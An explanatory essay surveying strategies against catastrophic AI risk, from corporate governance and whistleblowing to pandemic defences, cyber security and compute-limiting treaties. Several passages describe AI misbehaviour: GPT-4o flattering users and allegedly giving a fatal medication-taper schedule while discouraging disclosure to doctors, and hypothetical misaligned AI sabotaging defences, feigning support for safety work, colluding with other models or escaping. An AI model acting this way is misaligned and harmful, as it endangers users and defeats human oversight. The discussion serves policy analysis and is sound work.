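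Insurers have less influence when insurance is voluntary. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, and developers carried on. Insurance is compulsory for American nuclear reactor operators, who must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. In return, the law caps what they owe. Congress introduced the cap in 1957 partly because companies would not build reactors without it, so a similar cap for AI could make dangerous projects easier to finance.

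### Investors and boards

OpenAI's board had more formal power over a frontier developer than most campaigners could hope for, because it controlled the company through a nonprofit and did not answer to shareholders. In 2017 the funder now called Coefficient Giving gained a say in the board's membership by granting OpenAI $30 million, and it helped choose Helen Toner as a director. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

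Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. They had also explained so little that employees had no strong reason to take their side. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that some of the directors later explained the decision in court, but that was much too late to affect the outcome. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might do better, though staff with valuable shares would still have a lot to lose.

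Investors then pushed OpenAI further from its original structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its 2025 funding conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but kept it after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general also secured a rule that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions, and a safety committee with the power to stop a release. They got more than Musk did, without a trial, because they already had authority over charities. The committee's power will only make a difference if its members are willing to overrule management when a release is worth billions.

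A small investor has almost no leverage now. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, of which Amazon supplied $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. These three companies therefore provided 90% of the money. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing, so both profit when developers train larger models. Nvidia would be very hard to replace and could demand safety conditions, but it has little reason to. (Governments can restrict its sales through export controls.)

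*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a forum post about ways to influence AI researchers and companies, lists divestment as a possible aim. When a pension fund sells its shares to another investor, the company loses nothing directly. Divestment costs the company money only if enough investors stay away to make new capital more expensive. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, so boycotting that sale would do more than selling the shares later.

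### Customers can make a company less careful

The clearest case of ChatGPT's users reversing an OpenAI decision was a setback for safety. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people, with GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

A wrongful-death suit against OpenAI concerns medical advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that Wan Bowen, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents say GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it completely in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, and OpenAI removed the model from the consumer version of ChatGPT at about the same time.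 OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. No court has ruled on the claims.

Customers can easily leave an AI company because its competitors sell similar products, but this also means that a boycott of one company mostly sends money to another frontier developer. A boycott could still reward caution if customers agreed on a standard and moved to whichever company met it. Large buyers are better placed to do this because they can write testing and security requirements into their contracts. But they usually care most about reliability and price, and a government buyer can also use a contract to demand looser safeguards.

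### What can employees do?

The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is the strongest evidence that employees can overrule the people formally in charge. They succeeded because nearly all of them threatened to leave together and another employer was ready to hire them. They were also trying to restore a popular chief executive and protect the value of their shares, so the revolt gives little evidence of whether they would take the same risk for safety.

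In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for the ability to slow development. The 1,224 employees who signed it are probably less than a fifth of the workforce, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 staff between them in 2025 and have grown since. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made it safer to sign but also suggests that it asked for little they opposed. A letter in which employees promised to stop work on a particular training run unless outsiders had reviewed it would put much more pressure on a company, but would be much harder to sign.

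Smaller groups can win narrower demands, as when staff objections led Brockman to give up his $25 million political donation. In 2024 OpenAI also dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. In both cases employees objected to something embarrassing that the company could abandon with little loss.

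An employee who discovers a danger can also tell a regulator. Since January 2026, California has forbidden frontier developers to punish staff who report a serious risk of catastrophe, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers only employees whose job involves managing such risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem by accident may not qualify. Whistleblower laws elsewhere often protect only reports of lawbreaking, a serious gap because most dangerous AI development is legal. Even where a report is protected, it helps only if the person who receives it has the power to act.

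### Could researchers be persuaded or paid to leave?

A much-discussed 2022 forum post argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone should spend more time trying to delay it. It compares the problem with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but does not rely on them, and also tries to slow the programme through measures such as sanctions and encouraging scientists to defect. Israeli strategists would not abandon these efforts just because Iran might get a bomb eventually, since people are safer every year it doesn't have one. The author thought that anyone pessimistic about alignment should see AI the same way, and was surprised that so few of them tried to persuade leading researchers to stop.

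The author once tried this with EleutherAI, a group that published large language models openly. Many of its members already accepted that advanced AI was dangerous. The author joined the group's online chat and politely argued with several members for about an hour that speeding up research shortened everyone's lives. Some conceded that publishing one technical advance had been a mistake, or that they might be too fond of releasing interesting work. Soon afterwards the group began using its models for alignment research, as it had already said it would. The author did not know whether the conversation had made any lasting difference.

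One friendly argument is very weak evidence, especially with people who already agreed about the danger. The post suggests that a permanent organisation could get better evidence by comparing approaches and talking to the same researchers more than once. It could also help those who wanted to leave find other work. Because it would be talking to people who already build advanced AI, it would run little risk of attracting new ones to the field by making AI sound powerful.

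The main objection, raised by a commenter under the post, is that the most careful people would leave first. If researchers at DeepMind who took the danger somewhat seriously gave up, people at Meta who cared less might build AGI instead. Less careful people can also replace more careful ones within a single company. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them careful, and ten of the careful ones leave. If two of their ten replacements are careful, the company has 12 careful researchers left and has lost only the time it takes to recruit and train new people.

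The author replied that careful researchers do little good if their work is making models more capable, and that nobody should try to persuade DeepMind's alignment staff to leave. A researcher who became worried but stayed might still push the company towards safer work. These are good replies to the objection about careful people, but they do not show that departures would slow AI progress. For that, the author relied on a second claim, that progress depended on a few organisations with rare skills. In a later discussion on the same forum, one participant argued that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all closed, nobody else would pursue AGI with the same determination. Others answered that Meta was already trying and that former staff would found new companies.

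The second claim is much weaker now than it was in 2022. The author conceded then that delaying tactics would probably fail once everyone knew that $1 billion to $10 billion was enough to build AGI. Nobody knows what AGI will cost, but investors gave OpenAI more than $100 billion in a single round, and xAI and several Chinese companies are now trying to build it too. If a few dozen people were persuaded to stop, others would still have the idea and the money to continue.

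*Reshaping the AI Industry* suggests attracting researchers with better pay, more interesting problems or a more pleasant place to work, and being open about the reason. It predicts that this will work better on people entering the field than on its stars. Stars move for money, as Meta showed when it hired from its rivals in 2025, but their employers can offer more to keep them. Hiring 200 researchers at $5 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on all its AI safety work in 2026. The same money would hire many more newcomers, provided there were senior people to supervise them.

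One commenter warned that accusing researchers of hastening the apocalypse would make them less willing to listen to anyone else. *Reshaping the AI Industry* likewise warns that public or legal pressure makes private persuasion harder. An organisation that wants to recruit researchers should probably let other groups bring the lawsuits.

### Local opposition to data centres

Residents can often delay a data centre by opposing its planning permission, though most of them object to bills and noise rather than to AI. One forum commenter argued that this need not matter to people worried about extinction, comparing them to an environmental group trying to stop a coal plant. The commenter said the group would be foolish not to help neighbours who wanted to save their view, since delays cost money and the builder might give up.

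The comparison with power plants works best when good sites are scarce. A power plant has to be near the people who use its electricity, but a company can train a model almost anywhere and serve it to the same customers. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next county.

Limits on the electricity grid are harder to avoid because they can affect a whole region. In August 2026, Texas, where OpenAI has a huge site at Abilene, paused grid approvals. Such a pause can delay several developers at once, so none gains much on its neighbours. But it does not shut down data centres that already have power, and companies can install gas turbines or build in another state. A developer with plenty of computing power elsewhere may lose very little, while a newcomer waiting for its first large site could fall a year behind.

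## Which strategies work on society rather than on AI developers?

Restraining today's AI companies may not be enough, because each generation of models soon becomes cheap enough for many others to build. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures and adds that 29 organisations had already used more compute than GPT-3 needed. Small teams can also strip the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The paper therefore calls for society to adapt, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who has them.

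International policing might deter an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, better software might make it fail, and backup generators might keep hospitals running if it succeeds. The paper compares restrictions on AI with cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation with preparing for a warmer climate. The comparison is weaker for existential risks, since nobody can repair the damage after extinction. Against these risks, recovery measures help only if they stop a smaller disaster from becoming an irreversible one.

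Governments and funders have begun to take adaptation seriously. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes societal resilience one of its four main research areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists British government grants of up to £4 million in total and a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation. But resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers, and the resilience programme OpenAI describes includes protecting children who use AI. According to the report, there is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI.

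### Stopping a pandemic

A pathogen designed with AI might be unlike anything doctors have seen, so the most useful defences don't depend on knowing what it is. *The four pillars*, a plan from the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, relies on protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them, early detection and rapid medical treatment. Vaccines and drugs can't be developed until someone has studied the pathogen, and the other measures would keep society running until then.

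Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, favours reusable respirators with a tight rubber seal. Each lets through about a hundredth of airborne particles, so if an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, only about a ten-thousandth gets through. He hopes to bring the price down to between $5 and $10. The masks keep for 20 years, so that would be 25 to 50 cents per person per year.

In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd suggests detecting outbreaks by regularly sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater and flagging anything that grows exponentially. This could reveal a virus that nobody knew to look for, even if it spread for weeks before making people ill.

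None of these measures has to stop an outbreak alone. Suppose that each infected person infects three others, and that each measure cuts transmission by 40%. With one measure, each case leads to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 new ones. Here is what happens to an outbreak that starts with 100 people:

| Measures | New cases per case | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 5.9 million |
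| One | 1.8 | about 36,000 |
| Two | 1.08 | about 216 |
| Three | 0.65 | about 1 |

The outbreak still grows slowly with two measures, but with three it shrinks and ends after about 284 cases, including the original 100. Once a city has two measures, a third that cuts transmission by only 8% is enough to make the outbreak shrink. Anyone who tried the measures one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them worked. The calculation assumes that the measures act independently, and a third measure would add less if it mainly protected people who were already staying at home.

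In *My response to AI 2027*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025) makes a similar calculation. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and strengthening immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. This is optimistic, because common estimates for measles are 12 to 18 new cases per case in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would leave it spreading.

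An attacker could also infect many people directly. If a million people caught the disease at the start, three measures in the earlier example would still leave about 2.8 million cases, far short of extinction. Mirror life is a harder problem. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognise them. If mirror bacteria lived in soil and water, cutting transmission between people would not stop them, though respirators and filtered buildings could still protect some people. Buterin concedes that his argument does not cover this case.

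According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team, which has given out hundreds of millions of dollars in biosecurity grants, thinks its plan could at least halve the worst biological risks. This is the team's judgement of its own plan. The equipment is cheap, much of it would also prevent ordinary respiratory disease, and it would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. The plan would do nothing about a government that used AI to control its population.

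### Can cyber defence keep up?

AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software. Todd mentions that Anthropic's model Mythos found one that had survived 27 years of human review. Defenders can use such a model to repair programs, but attackers can also use it to break in, and they need only one flaw. Hospitals and power companies may take months to install a repair.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because a software company with tools as good as the attackers' can find and fix the flaws in its code before releasing it. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and that a powerful tool available only to attackers would do a lot of damage in the short term. Developers could help defenders by giving them access to a new model before everyone else.

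Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an older paper from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for making software secure since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program only the permissions it needs, so that a break-in at one point does not expose the whole machine. The difficulty, in their view, is that the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on less secure foundations. They expect organisations to respond to a major attack by spending more on the same familiar methods, because an emergency makes untested ones look risky. They would rather replace insecure software gradually, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

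AI may make rebuilding software cheaper. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on automatically translating old code into a language that prevents a common class of errors. If translation becomes reliable, cost will be a much smaller obstacle than it was when Peterson and colleagues wrote.

Better security could prevent an attack on the power grid, the theft of a dangerous model, or an escaped AI system copying itself onto other people's computers. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the last two are no longer far-fetched. But security does little against an AI system that people trust, because they will give it their passwords willingly.

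### Better forecasts and better advice

Society can have good defences and still fail to use them. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely known. Some people therefore try to improve how institutions notice and respond to danger.

One method is to ask forecasters for probabilities and score them afterwards, often by squared error, where lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, officials learn whose forecasts to trust. This works well for questions that are settled within months, such as whether any model will pass a given hacking test by June, but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented ones.

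AI tools could also check claims, compare policies and warn people when someone is manipulating them. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI adviser that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. He points to a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for signs of fraud. Since universal adoption would take too long, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AI models.

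Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that such defences will arrive in time. In a comment on Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, even though the harm had already appeared. An adviser's loyalty to its user is also a form of alignment, so an adviser built on a misaligned model might mislead its user. Comparing several models helps only if they do not all have the same fault.

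Institutional reform can be much simpler. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI systems from important roles. Rules like these could stop a society from gradually handing control to AI through steps that each looked efficient. They would not help much against competition, since two governments can both understand the danger and still be afraid to slow down first. Some tools could even make it easier to seize power, since an AI system that helps a ministry understand its country can also help it watch its citizens.

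### Could more intelligent people solve the problem?

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) thinks alignment may be too hard for today's researchers to solve in time. He therefore recommends enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more capable people could solve it. The most discussed route is reproductive genetics.

In its simplest form, a couple undergoing IVF has a laboratory read the DNA of several embryos, estimates which child would score highest on an intelligence test, and implants that embryo. Some American companies already sell such predictions. The gain depends on the number of embryos and on how much their predicted scores differ:

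expected gain = (average advantage of the best embryo, in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of the predictions)

The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of accurate predictions among siblings is 3 IQ points, the expected gain is 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points. A family might value that, but it is unlikely to produce someone who can solve a problem no one before them could solve. Larger gains would require techniques still under development, such as safely editing many genes at once or making hundreds of eggs from other cells.

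Time is a more serious obstacle. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047 or 2048, and would probably need several more years to become a useful researcher. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts that spring, and their median was 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives this century. The oldest children would still be in kindergarten on the Metaculus date and would be finishing university on the experts' date.

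Benson-Tilsen replies that people should also prepare for AGI that comes in 20 or 50 years. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years, with a median date of around 2075. AI has improved a great deal since then, so AGI may come sooner than he estimated, but his argument does not depend on those estimates. Even if AGI will probably come soon, projects that take 30 years can go unfunded because everyone backs only their first choices, as with the treaty work discussed earlier.

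The argument is sound given its assumptions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives after 2055, and that enhanced researchers would then lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The project would lower the overall risk by three points, which is a lot for a small field. A moratorium would make the project more valuable by giving the children time to grow up. But the ten-point reduction is a guess, and reaching it would require much larger gains than choosing among ten embryos can offer.

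Enhancement might also bring AGI closer. Benson-Tilsen believes progress towards AGI depends largely on a few exceptional thinkers. If so, producing more of them would speed up that progress unless they were also unusually cautious, and parents cannot choose their children's careers. Unequal access could give a small group a lasting advantage, and some people object to selecting embryos at all.

### Spreading power and sharing the benefits

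Peterson and colleagues propose having many AI systems that serve different people and keep one another in check. They argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, and that it works tolerably well because no single person or institution controls it. They also argue that anyone able to give one all-powerful AI the right goals should be able to create such a system instead, without having to decide what all of humanity ought to want.

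A balance of power requires secure computers, since otherwise the most capable AI could take over the others. It also requires that nobody gets too far ahead. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin covers the worst case, in which one developer makes a sudden discovery and uses it to find every other improvement before its rivals can react.

Having many AI systems does not guarantee a balance either. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, points out that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the models may share the same flaws. If all of them were misaligned, they might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Todd, who also wants a balance of power, warns that publishing every model would eventually give everyone the ability to make advanced biological weapons. He would prefer countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to build up enough expertise to test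 American models and demand safety measures.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, to which they say they see no simple answer. They imagine countries designing a shared automatic defence system and switching it on together. But whichever country could build it first might attack the others instead, and every country would know this.

Another approach is to make winning the race less valuable. Suppose two countries are competing to build advanced AI worth 100 to the world, and each can race or be cautious. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, but a country that races against a cautious one has an 80% chance. If one races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and if both race, the chance is 30%. The table shows what one country can expect:

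| How they divide the benefits | Its choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | Be cautious | 50 | 17 |
| | Race | 68 | 35 |
| Winner gets 60, loser gets 40 | Be cautious | 50 | 37 |
| | Race | 48 | 35 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, if the winner takes everything, but does better by being cautious if they share. The result depends on these numbers, but it shows how a promise to share could make an agreement to slow down easier to keep. Todd proposes such a treaty, which he calls a grand bargain. Its obvious weakness is that the winner might not pay. A share of the wealth would also be little comfort to a country that expected its rival to use AI to conquer it.

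### Would any of this stop a superintelligence?

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens. He argues that such an attack might fail if people had good defences. A substantial chance of failure could deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

The main objection is that people cannot prepare for everything a superintelligence might think of. Demski expects it to find a better method than any we could plan against. He adds that AI systems would be developing the defences by then, so misaligned ones could ensure that the important defences never worked. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo imagines such an AI loudly supporting all kinds of protective projects except those that would stop it.

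Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, suggested a partial check in the same discussion. Human experts and the AI would separately list the 50 most promising defences, and a good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. His doubt seems justified, because an AI can leave an idea out for innocent reasons and the test requires experts who can recognise the best ideas without its help.

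Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the misaligned AI would be. Buterin says that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack, but thinks it would lose if it were six months behind. Davidson answers that physical construction takes years, so six months may not matter much. Kokotajlo also agrees that there will be more time to build defences if AGI arrives later.

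The objection is convincing when the threat is an AI that people trust and that is far more capable than everything else. It is much weaker when the threat is a terrorist group using a stolen model, or an escaped AI that is good at hacking but still makes mistakes. Such systems will probably exist before a superintelligence does, if one ever does. Surviving that period is worthwhile in itself, and it gives researchers more time to work on alignment.

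How much to spend on these measures depends on how the risk of a biological catastrophe compares with the risk of an AI takeover. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1% to 3% in our lifetimes. If his plan halved it, that would remove 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, quoted earlier, is about 45%. Both are personal judgements, but someone who accepts them should want most of the effort to go into preventing a takeover, and should still buy the respirators because they are cheap. It also makes sense to buy them early, because a misaligned AI could sabotage a plan to make respirators more easily than it could get rid of those already in people's homes.

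## How could governments limit AI development by law and treaty?

Governments could try to stop companies from building a superintelligence. The main laws on frontier AI are less restrictive. They mostly require developers to test their models, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some apply only above a certain amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

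| Law | Who has the strictest duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
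| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European fine is by far the largest. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to a limit on AI development, but it mainly affects models offered in Europe. Illinois forbids AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, which regulates a use of AI rather than its development.

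These laws depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes an outside auditor, which California's law doesn't require. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor pays no fine.

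That month, the United States and China also announced an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, neither of which limits development. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two governments could do this technical work before they agree on any limit.

### Where did the idea of a halt come from?

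Katja Grace's December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* challenged the view, held by many people who feared advanced AI, that slowing it down was impossible or too extreme to discuss. She pointed out that societies had held back other valuable technologies, including human cloning, nuclear power and genetically modified food. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because a country that builds an uncontrollable AI first would die with everyone else rather than gain an advantage. Racing may therefore not be in a country's interest even if its rival races.

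Her examples show that restraint is possible, but AI is harder to restrain than most of the technologies she cites. Few investors had billions of dollars in human cloning, and nuclear power slowed in some countries while others kept building. The argument about racing also works only on leaders who believe the danger is real. A leader who puts the risk at 1% and fears conquest by a rival may still want to race.

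In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No major developer agreed. Later proposals relied on governments instead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared four possible futures: an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They preferred the halt, and to make it possible they recommended building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous development quickly. Governments could build one without first agreeing on when to use it.

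### Why do most proposals limit compute?

MIRI published a draft treaty for such a halt in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit what AI systems can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model already exists. Developers can, however, estimate a training run's compute in advance.

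Compute is also easier to find than code or ideas. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find.

Inspectors must then work out what the chips are doing. They can measure power use, install cameras, or rerun a sample of the work an operator has declared and see whether the results match. They can also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires much faster connections than running one for customers, so chips with slow connections could still run existing models but would be almost useless for training new large ones.

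These methods are not ready for use between rivals who expect each other to cheat. The draft cites an estimate that ideal security mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and it relies on inspectors at data centres in the meantime. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Some models perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, so a limit on training compute alone could miss part of their ability.

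### MIRI's plan: a halt led by the United States and China

The draft sets three compute limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
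| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using models that large, since many are already public, but nobody could train another general-purpose one.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The cluster limit also fits the agreement's compute limits. Someone with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s running efficiently could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

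Larger hidden clusters are much more dangerous. Suppose a country owns the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1.5% of them. Those 15,000 chips could complete a banned training run in under 19 hours. The draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at 24 hours' notice.

The inspections have a serious weakness. The council that approves them would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each country would still run its own intelligence effort, and a refusal would look suspicious. But military data centres, the most obvious place for a government to cheat, could receive less intrusive checks. The veto and the weaker military checks make cheating easier, though the two rivals might not sign without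 them.

The coalition would respond to violations with measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could disable facilities by force. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The agreement would have no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong protection against misuse.

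The draft says that inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. But by February 2026, Anthropic was less sure that this was true of its own models. If existing models can do substantial research, inspectors must also monitor how people use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder and warn that it might become impossible if governments wait.

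### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 rather than trying to prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps. Its author wrote part of the scenario and strongly supports it.

First, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips by checking customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The two countries then move the chips to licensed sites that each side can audit.

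*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that all new training stops while the governments negotiate. When training resumes, developers must publish what they do in their training centres, including their methods and activity logs. Customers' conversations stay private, and developers keep the finished models' weights private too, since a secret project could use published weights to catch up.

The two governments then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. During this pause, these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres while people and other AI systems watch them. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

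According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Someone who thinks the present risk is only 5% would therefore have no reason to accept Plan A based on his numbers.

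The scenario gives much more detail on how each country would monitor the other than on how they would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario lacks decision procedures. If Chinese auditors consider an American training method too dangerous and the Americans disagree, someone has to decide whether training stops. In the scenario, the two sides would talk and perhaps agree to ban the method. MIRI's draft handles this better, because inspectors from either country can refuse a medium-sized run, and the head of its technical body can tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

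### Removing the chips

The AI researcher David Krueger proposes shutting down the factories that make the most advanced AI chips, along with the companies that supply their equipment, and getting rid of the chips already in use. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people well above the market price for chips they hand in. Countries would check one another's compliance and might have to watch former employees to make sure they did not restart the industry.

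MIRI considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them, rather than monitoring the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond, whereas a country that still had monitored chips could start training as soon as it expelled the inspectors. MIRI still chose to keep the chips because people could go on using today's AI and because it expected monitoring to work.

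Krueger argues that consumers would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. But advanced factories also make processors for phones and computers, so someone would have to decide which production lines could continue, and inspectors would have to stay to make sure those lines did not switch to AI chips. His proposal doesn't settle either issue.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Krueger's proposal |
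|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Training compute, large unmonitored clusters and some AI research | The speed of AI progress and the level of ability allowed | The existence of advanced AI chips and the means to make them |
| **Who checks** | An international technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, intelligence agencies | The United States and China audit each other, and the public can read research logs | Participating countries check one another |
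| **What happens to violators** | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | If the deal collapses, data centres built under it are destroyed | Not specified |
| **When it ends** | When the coalition judges AI development safe, with no fixed date | Around 2040 in the scenario, later if alignment remains unsolved | No end date |

### How quickly do better algorithms defeat a compute limit?

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year because researchers keep making training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continues, after five years the same limit will allow the equivalent of 3⁵ = 243 times as much training. If efficiency instead improves sixfold each year, it will allow 6⁵ = 7,776 times as much.

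For MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, this means:

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Training that 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after five years, at today's efficiency | Compute then needed for what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
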